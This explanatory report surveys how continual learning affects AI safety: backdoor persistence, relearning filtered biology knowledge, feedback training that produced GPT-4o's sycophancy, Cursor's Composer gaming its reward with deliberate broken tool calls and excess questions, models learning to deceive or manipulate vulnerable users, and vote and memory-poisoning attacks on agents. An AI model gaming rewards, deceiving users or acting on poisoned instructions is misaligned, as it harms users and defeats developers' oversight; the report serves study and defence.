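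Other kinds of later training removed backdoors more thoroughly. When the researchers put the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. Training aimed at the bad behaviour needed much less data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate below 30 percent, and 2,000 such examples brought Pythia's almost to zero. The developer in these tests did not need to know the trigger, only that the model was giving unwanted German answers. A developer who doesn't suspect that CodeBot sabotages one company's code has no reason to write examples that would correct it.

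The hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues studied in 2026 also faded when harmless chats followed the bad data, though not completely.

Most of this evidence concerns an attacker who stops after planting the backdoor. When a system keeps learning from a stream of data, the attacker can add more poison as the old effect fades. Suppose updates on clean data halve a backdoor's success rate every week and the attacker's new examples add 20 points. If the effects simply add up, the rate will settle at 40 percent after each week's poison. Learning from clean data would protect CodeBot only if it erased the backdoor faster than the attacker could rebuild it. Repairing the model once would not end the attack, so the developer would also have to keep out new poison.

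### Relearning what the developer filtered out

Later updates can also teach a model dangerous facts that its developer withheld. Refusal training leaves such facts in the model and teaches it not to share them, whereas filtering removes documents about those facts before pretraining so that the model never learns them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the filtering of pretraining data on models with 6.9 billion weights. They measured knowledge of biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main pretraining data. On questions where the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities.

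The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, generally failed within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

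A hundred harmless examples can break a refusal because the model already has the ability that the refusal blocks, but they can't restore a fact that the model never learned and the examples don't contain. Ordinary drift is therefore unlikely to bring back filtered knowledge. Updates meant to make a system more capable could do so if they supply the missing facts.

An AI laboratory assistant might learn from the papers its users upload. If 1,000 biologists each gave it one 10,000-token paper a day, it would train on 10 million tokens a day. In about a month, it would pass the total that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Relearning should take longer than that, because most of the papers would have nothing to do with weapons. But no single update would need to teach the assistant anything alarming, and no user would need bad intentions. The assistant could learn a laboratory technique from one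 paper and the properties of a virus from another weeks later.

An attacker could speed this up by choosing the papers. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that filtering would then lose much of its protective value, as it already has for open models that anyone can fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that causing this loss would be slow and expensive. Their retraining text came from a collection of 24,453 documents, whose creators reported spending more than $200,000 on it and its related tests. O'Brien and colleagues expect actually dangerous material to be harder to assemble. They also acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much training in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. Their experiments used one concentrated dataset, so they don't show how much a system would retain from the same text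 spread across months of other work.

A system can also use dangerous facts it was never trained on. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. An AI laboratory assistant that looks up papers and then trains on its own work would combine the two in normal use.

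O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a database that only trusted users' sessions can search. The developer would also have to exclude those sessions from training, or the restricted facts could enter weights that serve everyone. Sensitive knowledge could still build up from the remaining sessions, so the developer could ask the system the same biology questions after every update and watch for a gradual rise in its score.

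## What happens when a product learns from its users' reactions?

Few users will write poisoned training examples, but nearly all react to what a product gives them. They accept suggestions, press thumbs-up buttons and abandon conversations, and a developer can train a model on those reactions. This feedback is inexpensive to collect and comes from real work. But training on it also rewards whatever users like, which can include flattery, false reassurance and help that the model should refuse to give.

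### From a reaction to a weight update

Suppose CodeBot fixes a bug and the programmer keeps the fix. Software turns that reaction into a number, such as 1 if the fix is still in the code an hour later and 0 if it is gone. Most answers get no clear reaction, so the developer may train a reward model, like the second model in RLHF, to predict the number for any answer. It scores several of CodeBot's answers to the same request, and training changes CodeBot's weights:

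w_new = w_old + η × A × ∇log P(answer)

A is the answer's score minus the average score for that request. The update makes answers that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. Truth and safety affect the update only if the score reflects them.

| Step | Honest error | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| A user reacts | The user misses a hidden fault, or likes a harmful answer | An attacker praises false answers |
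| Software records the reaction | A user who gave up looks the same as one who was satisfied | One person votes from many accounts |
| A reward model learns to predict reactions | It rewards emojis or length instead of quality | Someone with access to the ratings reverses a few |
| Training raises the score | The model finds answers that score well but serve users badly | The attacker's preference reaches everyone who shares the weights |

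Meta has used this approach on its Meta AI chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples to predict when users would give an answer a "Love" reaction. The researchers combined it with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They filtered the reactions only lightly and kept adversarial examples, partly to avoid adding unexpected biases. The safety model therefore had to offset the reward for any harmful answers that users loved.

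Attackers can also target the reward model. In *SAFER* (2025), researchers reversed between 0.5 and 5 percent of the preference labels used to train a reward model, choosing the examples that mattered most for safety. The model became much worse at judging safety but stayed about as good at judging ordinary chat, so a developer who checked only chat quality could have missed the attack. An ordinary user could not do this directly, because it requires access to the stored labels.

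### What did Tay learn?

The public record does not show how Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned, although people often cite it as an AI system that its users corrupted. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within about a day, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website had said the chatbot would get "smarter" the more people chatted with it.

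Some of Tay's messages required no learning. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) reported that users could ask Tay to repeat a message and it would post it. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay began by parroting users and later produced offensive messages of its own. Tay may have learned these from the attack, or it may have been responding to hostile text in the conversation.

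In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "vulnerability", but did not identify the vulnerability or explain whether conversations had changed Tay's model. The incident is therefore good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot within hours, but weak evidence about how feedback affects a model's weights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

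OpenAI has explained a similar failure in much more detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and in one update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this signal, better use of memory, fresher data and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

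Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The order switches at one third, so a modest change in the weight of the ratings can reverse what the model learns, even though neither signal has changed.

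Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

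The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause it. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, which then scores well in a test based on their ratings. The expert testers noticed something because they judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI spent two days monitoring the new version. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

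OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals or a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so we cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users later regret bad advice, but not when they never learn it was bad.

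### Cursor's five-hour cycle

OpenAI's update went through a separate review before release. Cursor, the coding-assistant company, has made the whole process much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on live use.

Each of Cursor's update cycles takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if performance has not dropped significantly. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the training data comes from almost the same model it is updating. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

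The researchers' A/B test of Composer 1.5 found modest improvements. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. They did not publish sample sizes or margins of error.

The only test Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. Such a test can show that an update has made Composer worse at coding, but not that it has made Composer more willing to write malware, and they mention no check for that.

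Composer gamed its reward in two reported cases. In the first, Cursor discarded any training example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Suppose that on a hard task CodeBot makes a valid attempt 90 percent of the time and a broken call 10 percent of the time. Training penalises the valid attempts that fail and ignores the broken calls. As valid attempts become less likely, broken calls become more likely, even though they are never rewarded. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures.

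In the second case, part of the reward depended on the code that Composer edited, so Composer could not be penalized for code it did not write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward never discouraged asking too often. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

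Training on live use seems to be only part of how Cursor improves Composer. For Composer 2, the company ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks that imitated real sessions, with extra rewards for good style and communication. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which Cursor published with that model's release in May 2026, described 25 times as many artificial tasks as before and did not mention live training. It also reported more elaborate cheating. In one exercise, Composer was supposed to rebuild a deleted feature but recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor used AI agents that monitored the training to find and diagnose such cases.

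### Do real users expose the gaming?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to game its reward, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code, so they object when the model cheats, and each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want.

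Meta's experience supports the claim in cases where users dislike the result. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that Meta trained to increase engagement in social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 percent. Version 12 used far more emojis, and engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent in a seven-day A/B test.

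The A/B test showed that the model had become good at scoring well on the reward model instead of pleasing users. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65 percent as a warning. They also found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward. They tried five kinds, including "Love" reactions and written complaints, but kept only thumbs-up ratings and whether the user continued chatting. Those two helped select training examples, while the main reward came from trained annotators' preferences.

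Cursor's own examples support the claim less well. The company discovered the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, and the post does not attribute the discovery of either case to users' complaints. Users may see no reason to complain when they get a question instead of a bad edit.

The claim fails when users are happy with a harmful result. Suppose a programmer asks CodeBot to stop a connection error, and it switches off a security check. The error disappears and the programmer keeps the edit, which a system like Cursor's would count as a success. If an attacker exploits the gap a year later, nobody will connect the damage with that edit. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, too soon to reflect such delayed damage. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result. However, a complete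 result can also hide a fault.

Some users also want harmful responses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a conversation from real chat logs in which a user got a model to break its rules and then responded with approval. A system trained on that approval would learn to break its rules again. One example doesn't establish how common such conversations are, but it shows that even accurately recorded approval can reward unsafe behavior.

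### Learning which users to manipulate

A model may also learn to behave badly only towards people who will reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then began another round with the updated model.

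The experiments simulated four situations. In one, users with problems such as addiction asked a chatbot therapist for support. In another, users asked the model to book something, but the booking tool failed with an error the users could not see. The other two involved advice about risky actions and questions about politics. When all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded and agree with extreme political views.

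Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2 percent of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they could be influenced into rewarding harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

The reward explains why such a small group is enough. Suppose the 2% of users who are vulnerable give +1 to a harmful answer and −1 to a good one, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that answers everyone well scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and a model that harms everyone scores −0.96. A model that harms only the vulnerable users scores 1. That is only 0.04 more than answering everyone well, but no feedback discourages it because all other users still get good answers. The developer would see average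 satisfaction rise slightly and might take this for an improvement.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. The tests did not include the kind of user who triggered the harmful behaviour. In this respect the behaviour resembles a backdoor, although nobody planted it.

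Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. This is discouraging for repeated character training, at least if the examples do not cover the situations in which users reward harm.

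In the second, another language model removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model being trained changed how it deceived users. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, it discouraged users from booking at all, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. The filter missed this subtler behaviour, which stayed in the training data and continued to earn good ratings.

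The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The descriptions of vulnerable users originally included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the model still learned to target them without such hints. Williams and colleagues also admit that the set-up for risky advice was unrealistic. The study shows what a model can learn from feedback training if a few users reliably reward harm, but not how many real users do so or how strongly.

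### One user's votes

Unlike the vulnerable users in that experiment, the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) wants to change the model for other users. The attacker can send prompts and vote on the answers, like any user, but cannot write the answers or access the training system.

An attacker can use votes to train a model towards false answers, even though people can vote only for what the model has already produced. The attacker uses prompts that make the model give the true answer on some attempts and the false one on others, and rewards only the false one. The model has to give both answers because the attacker cannot reward a false answer that never appears, and rewarding one that always appears changes little. Later training can carry the preference for the false answer over to ordinary questions that do not contain the attacker's prompt.

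In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them from the attacker. In a test with two possible answers, the rate at which the model chose a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5 percent to between 51 and 65 percent, depending on the type of prompt. For a false financial story, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. The model's general knowledge barely changed, so a broad test of ability would not have revealed the attack.

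Adding honest feedback gave little protection. With 10,000 ordinary examples for every 100 from the attacker, the model still chose the false financial story 73 percent of the time. As with poisoned documents, the number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the total.

The attack was much less effective when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 2,000 malicious votes, the model did not repeat the false claims about the animal or the financial news. With 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16 percent of the time. Insecure code was a more worrying exception, because the original 200 votes were enough to make the model write a known security flaw in 60 percent of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a fact that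 contradicts what it knows.

A second training method produced the false answer at a rate of only 11 percent in the two-answer test and 5 percent in open-ended answers, although the researchers call the effects comparable. They also built the feedback dataset themselves, so it never passed through a real company's filters. A provider could limit how many votes it uses from one account, but an attacker could open more accounts. GPT-5, a much larger model, gave the false answer in 43 percent of attempts when the researchers prompted it this way, but they did not train it on the votes. Their experiments therefore show that votes can change a small model for everyone, but they do not show that one person could do this to ChatGPT.

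### How honest users can wear down refusals

Training a product to satisfy its users can weaken its refusals even without an attacker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of users who object when CodeBot refuses to help them find security flaws. Because most of these users are honest, CodeBot learns to comply with such requests.

Suppose 1,000 people object to such a refusal, and 950 of them have permission to test the system in question. If CodeBot gives in, all 1,000 are pleased, including the 50 attackers. Rewarding satisfaction therefore means rewarding CodeBot every time it gives in, and this would be true even if 950 of the 1,000 were attackers. The honest majority makes the lesson look correct, because a reviewer who read 20 of these conversations would find, on average, 19 in which CodeBot was right to give in.

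Whether CodeBot should give in depends on how much harm the attackers do. If 950 honest users each gain one unit of benefit and 50 attackers each cause H units of harm, CodeBot should give in only when H is below 19. H may be that low for advice on checking for weak passwords, but not for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. The reward does not count this harm because the victims do not rate the conversation.

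The change could also be hard to see at first. Let p be the chance that CodeBot gives in when someone objects, and Δ the extra reward it gets for doing so. In a simple model in which training adjusts only this choice, each update changes the log-odds of giving in by

change in log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ η × p(1 − p) × Δ

When p is small, CodeBot rarely gives in, so it rarely earns the reward and learns slowly. Learning speeds up as p rises. If p starts at 2 percent, about three quarters of the updates needed to reach 50 percent happen before p reaches 10 percent. A developer who watched for the first few months might therefore conclude that the refusals were stable. Once the refusals had weakened, an attacker could get past them with a plain objection, without poisoning anything.

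Nobody has measured this process in a deployed product, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative presents it as a thought experiment. The closest test is Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment, in which a model with safety training stopped giving suitable advice because users preferred something else. An update to GPT-4o also made it yield more to what users wanted, but OpenAI's account concerns flattery and bad advice, not refusals of dangerous requests.

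Meta's social chat models show why developers want fewer refusals. The share of harmless requests from ordinary users that the models wrongly refused fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent across the 15 versions. Meta used automated checks to decide whether a refusal was a mistake, which is safer than counting how many users were pleased. But Nie and colleagues list no matching figure for dangerous requests that the models wrongly answered among their main measures of the model's responses. Without both figures, a developer cannot tell whether a model has become better at recognising harmless requests or just refuses less.

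A separate safety reward, like the one Meta used alongside its "Love" reactions, could counteract the pressure if it outweighs the reward for satisfying users who object to refusals. It would also have to score these cases accurately, which is difficult because a false claim to be a security professional reads much like a true one. A developer could instead leave disputed refusals out of satisfaction training and check users' credentials through their accounts, so that persistence alone doesn't get them permission. CodeBot might still learn from its other conversations that agreeing with people earns better ratings.

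## Is a system safer if it changes only its memory and tools?

A developer could freeze CodeBot's weights and let it learn only through its notes, skills and tools. People can usually read such updates, and the model remains the one evaluators tested. However, the contents of its memory still affect how the frozen model behaves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that a frozen model's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent when it was given strategies it had collected from ordinary programming tasks.

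### How an agent learns with frozen weights

After a task, an agent with a memory bank saves something from the session, such as a user's preference, a lesson or a record of the whole case. Before the next task, software searches the memory bank for related entries and adds them to the model's context. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for attacks on such agents, describes the two steps as

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

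c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t is the memory after session t, τ_t is the record of that session, and U is the process that updates the memory. When the user makes a request x_t, the search ρ finds the entries c_t in memory. The agent's answer depends on these entries as well as on the weights.

An agent can also save procedures. If CodeBot works out how to publish a software release, it can keep the steps as a skill to follow next time. It can write its own tools or download them from public code repositories. Some agents also rearrange their workflow, the sequence of model calls that produces an answer.

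These methods can work well. Shao and colleagues tested an agent that solved 60 percent of 50 software problems when it used strategies from its earlier work, up from 46 percent without them.

### How one false note leads to a later action

Suppose an attacker edits a software library's public help page to say, falsely, that programs must skip a certificate check. This check confirms that a program has connected to the right server.

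1. CodeBot opens the page while fixing a bug, so the claim enters the record of the session.
2. At the end of the session, CodeBot saves a short lesson about skipping the check. The lesson does not mention the page.
3. Three weeks later, a programmer asks CodeBot to connect a payment service using the same library. The search finds the lesson because it is relevant.
4. CodeBot writes the connection without the check. The connection works, and the programmer accepts it.
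5. CodeBot saves the job as a success, so its memory now holds two entries in favour of skipping the check.

The attacker controlled only the help page. *MemoryDojo* similarly limits its attackers, who can alter a tool's result but not the agent's instructions, the users' requests, the memory software or any later tool result.

The attack works only if every step succeeds. If CodeBot stored the claim in 80 percent of attempts, retrieved it in half of the relevant tasks and acted on it in 60 percent of those, the whole attack would succeed 24 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6). The overall risk can therefore be much lower than a high success rate at one step suggests.

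### What access do attackers need?

In AgentPoison (2024), an early attack of this kind, the attacker wrote malicious examples directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base. The agent retrieved these examples when a request contained a trigger, so they worked as a kind of backdoor. The attacker in MINJA (2025) did not need this access and only sent messages to the agent, which saved the poisoned records itself.

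*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls such attacks impractical because an attacker would need a victim's login to talk to the victim's agent. That objection is fair when each user has a separate memory, but if many users share one memory, an attacker may need only an ordinary account.

In other attacks, the attacker needs no login or direct access to the memory store and only has to get the agent to read a malicious page. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes Zombie Agents, a study in which web-searching agents read such pages, stored instructions from them and behaved differently when they later retrieved those instructions.

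Many agents store information in memory only if it seems useful. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to get malicious content past this filter. The attack succeeded in up to 95 percent of attempts and didn't reduce the agents' accuracy on ordinary requests, so users might not notice anything wrong.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) gives a better idea of the overall risk because it measures the whole attack, from storing a false memory to its effect on a later task. When the later task was closely related to the false memory, attacks succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of cases when they aimed to change an assistant's responses, and in 3.0 to 66.0 percent when they aimed to change an agent's actions. For unrelated tasks, the rates were at most 1 and 5 percent respectively, so an attacker has to guess what the victim will ask for.

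The differences between models came partly from how readily they acted on what they retrieved. In related tasks, a poisoned memory, once retrieved, affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's actions in 60 percent of cases and Gemini 3.1's in 89 percent.

The researchers also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. Each product stored the intended false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that commercial assistants are exposed, but the figure probably overstates the danger because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their main tests. They also counted any stored false memory as a success, whether or not the product later acted on it.

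### Do legitimate memories protect an agent?

An assistant used for months already holds many correct entries in memory, and these can compete with a false one. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested an attack meant to make agents use the wrong ID. It succeeded 60 percent of the time against GPT-4o-mini. When the memory started with correct and relevant entries, only 25 percent of attempts got a poisoned entry into memory.

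A Llama model accepted the poisoned entries but never acted on them when its memory held enough correct examples. Sending more of the attack's prompts made little difference, but the attack succeeded more often when the agent retrieved ten entries for each task instead of three.

These results suggest that new users are more exposed than established ones. But correct entries help only if the search returns them alongside the false one, so an attacker could choose a subject the memory doesn't cover, such as a library that CodeBot has never used.

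Ordinary security filters may not help much either. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, don't cover memory poisoning. *Hidden in Memory* suggests a reason, since its false memories worked best when they resembled useful context, such as a user's preference or a rule about how to do a job. A filter that looks for suspicious commands could easily miss these. Dash and colleagues also found that agents are easier to exploit when they write and retrieve memories more readily, so the features that make memory useful also increase the risk.

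### Can an agent become unsafe without an attacker?

Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's own learning leads to harmful behaviour. They studied four routes: training the model, collecting memories, making or importing tools, and rearranging the workflow. The table gives one main result for each.

| Route | What the agent did | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
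| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Base trained on problems it had set itself | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B kept strategies from programming tasks | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Qwen3-235B turned public code projects into tools | Rejections of projects with hidden malicious code | not applicable | 7.3% | 69.0% |
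| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B used the arrangement of steps that scored best | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The rows show that freezing the weights doesn't prevent large losses of safety. They don't show which route is the most dangerous, because they use different models and tests.

**Model.** In the self-training method, Absolute Zero, a model writes coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. All four Qwen models trained this way became less safe, scoring 4.5 to 7.8 points lower on HarmBench. Two of them specialised in code, and their refusal rates for malicious coding requests fell from 31.3 to 0.6 percent and from 32.5 to 5.0 percent.

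Shao and colleagues examined the training data of one coding model and found nothing openly harmful in it. They then fine-tuned the original model to reproduce the correct solutions, instead of using reinforcement learning. Its rate of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5 to 52.25 percent, compared with a fall to 63.5 percent with reinforcement learning. This fits O'Neill's observation that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. It also means that a developer cannot protect refusals just by having a model write its own harmless exercises.

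A second self-training method made a computer-operating agent more capable, but the agent also completed unsafe actions in 55.3 percent of test cases, up from 39.5 percent. On phishing websites, the figure rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent. To repair the Absolute Zero model in the table, the researchers trained it on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which recovered about three quarters of the lost safety.

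**Memory.** The agent with programming strategies refused fewer malicious requests, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The rise was smaller than the fall in refusals because many answers neither refused nor gave working malicious code.

Memory also led models to take bad shortcuts. The researchers wrote 40 case histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a bad action had earned high ratings. In the medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. In one run, a judge model marked 191 of 280 responses from seven models as unsafe, including 14 of GPT-5's 40 responses and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40. Without these memories, no model gave an unsafe response.

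Because the researchers built the bad pattern into the histories, these figures don't show how often a real memory would contain one. A simulation of a customer service agent gives some idea of how the pattern could arise. The agent stayed about as safe as it was at the start until round 60, when its behaviour suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund request, and it then associated refunds with good ratings. A single event caused this decline, whereas the self-trained models became less safe gradually.

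As a fix, the researchers instructed the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently. This restored some refusals and cut the average rate of unsafe shortcuts from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. The agent still solved 60 percent of the software problems, so this partial protection did not visibly reduce its performance.

Shao and colleagues tested tools that agents make themselves by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to write a tool. The second was similar but involved a security risk. On average, the agents handled 65.5 percent of the second tasks unsafely. Roughly half of these failures came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest from using a sound tool without the necessary checks.

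One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could identify patients. It was adequate for its first job and became unsafe only when the agent reused it. However, the main results don't include agents that did the second task without a saved tool, so we cannot tell how much reuse added to the risk.

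To test how models handle imported tools, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects, making 371 test cases. Six models each rejected between 0.3 and 7.3 percent of them. The rates were low partly because the instructions told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and use the code only for reference. When the researchers asked for a safety check first, Qwen3-235B rejected 69.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 68.5 percent.

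The researchers only proposed a fix for tools that agents make themselves. Software would scan each new tool for flaws before the agent saved it, and a second model would check it before the agent reused it in a new setting.

An automatic search tried different workflows, or arrangements of model calls, and kept the one that scored best on programming problems. This workflow generated three answers and then chose one. It tended to choose detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request may also be the most harmful. The attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent, and adding a sentence about safety to the choosing step reduced it only to 77.5 percent.

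This result weakens the argument that readable updates are safe. Anyone could have read the new workflow, but it generates three answers and picks the best, which looks harmless.

### How errors and values spread between agents

When several agents share a memory, one agent's mistake can reach the others. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments from *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) in which a poisoned private memory entered a shared store and influenced an agent that had never seen the original attack. Attacks succeeded in 38.2 percent of cases on one test and 34.7 percent on another. Checks on writing, retrieving and sharing memories cut both figures below 1 percent, but did not repair what the agents had already produced.

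The survey also covers *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week study of agents with lasting memory, communication accounts, files and control of a computer. The study reports 11 cases of failure, including some in which unsafe practices passed from one agent to another. These cases show that unsafe practices can spread between agents outside a narrow test, but they don't show how often this happens.

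There is less evidence about values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopted in conversation. The chatbots persuaded users to call up the same character in other chats, share prompts that produced it and post descriptions of it online. This spread depended on people carrying the character from one chat to the next.

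According to the post, future agents will probably share memory banks or even weight updates, which would let values spread without human help. Alex Mallen, a researcher cited in the post, argues that an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to write its values into a shared memory, while an agent that only wants to finish its task does not. The values of influence-seeking agents would therefore be more likely to spread, and Mallen considers most of them dangerous. This is a forecast about agents with such goals, and the experiments on shared memory do not test it.

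If an agent stores everything it has learned in ordinary text files, the agent or an attacker could copy its whole character by copying those files, without stealing the model's weights. The post still describes shared memories that people cannot read as a greater danger.

### Copying an entry or giving it more authority

The survey by Chen and colleagues distinguishes copying an entry from moving it into a new role, though people often treat these as the same change. Copying increases the number of places where the entry can influence an agent, while a new role can increase what the entry is allowed to do.

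Suppose CodeBot notes that one programmer skipped a certificate check during a local test. If three other agents copy the note, it exists in four places but still describes a single event. If CodeBot turns the note into a general rule, or a script that always skips the check, it affects every connection CodeBot makes, even if there is only one copy. To correct the problem fully, a developer would have to find the copies of the note and also any rule or script made from it, which a search for copies would miss.

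This can also happen to true information. The note about the local test was accurate and became dangerous only when CodeBot applied it more widely. The survey therefore argues that permission to store an entry should not count as permission to act on it.

An update gate could enforce this by labelling each entry with what its source may authorise. For example, a help page might inform an answer, but only the programmer could approve switching off a security check. The survey reports a test of such labels, *AuthMem-Bench* (2026), with 350 pairs of cases. In one version of the system, the labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9 percent to zero, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40 percent. The labels did better than the reminder to treat memories as references, although the two tests measured different things.

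### What deletion can and cannot undo

When an agent's memory is text, a developer can delete a bad entry and keep the rest, and a filter can inspect what the agent saved as well as what it read. Emptying the memory also restores the system that the evaluators tested, if the agent has changed nothing else. In Shao and colleagues' tests of bad shortcuts, the unsafe responses depended entirely on the memories.

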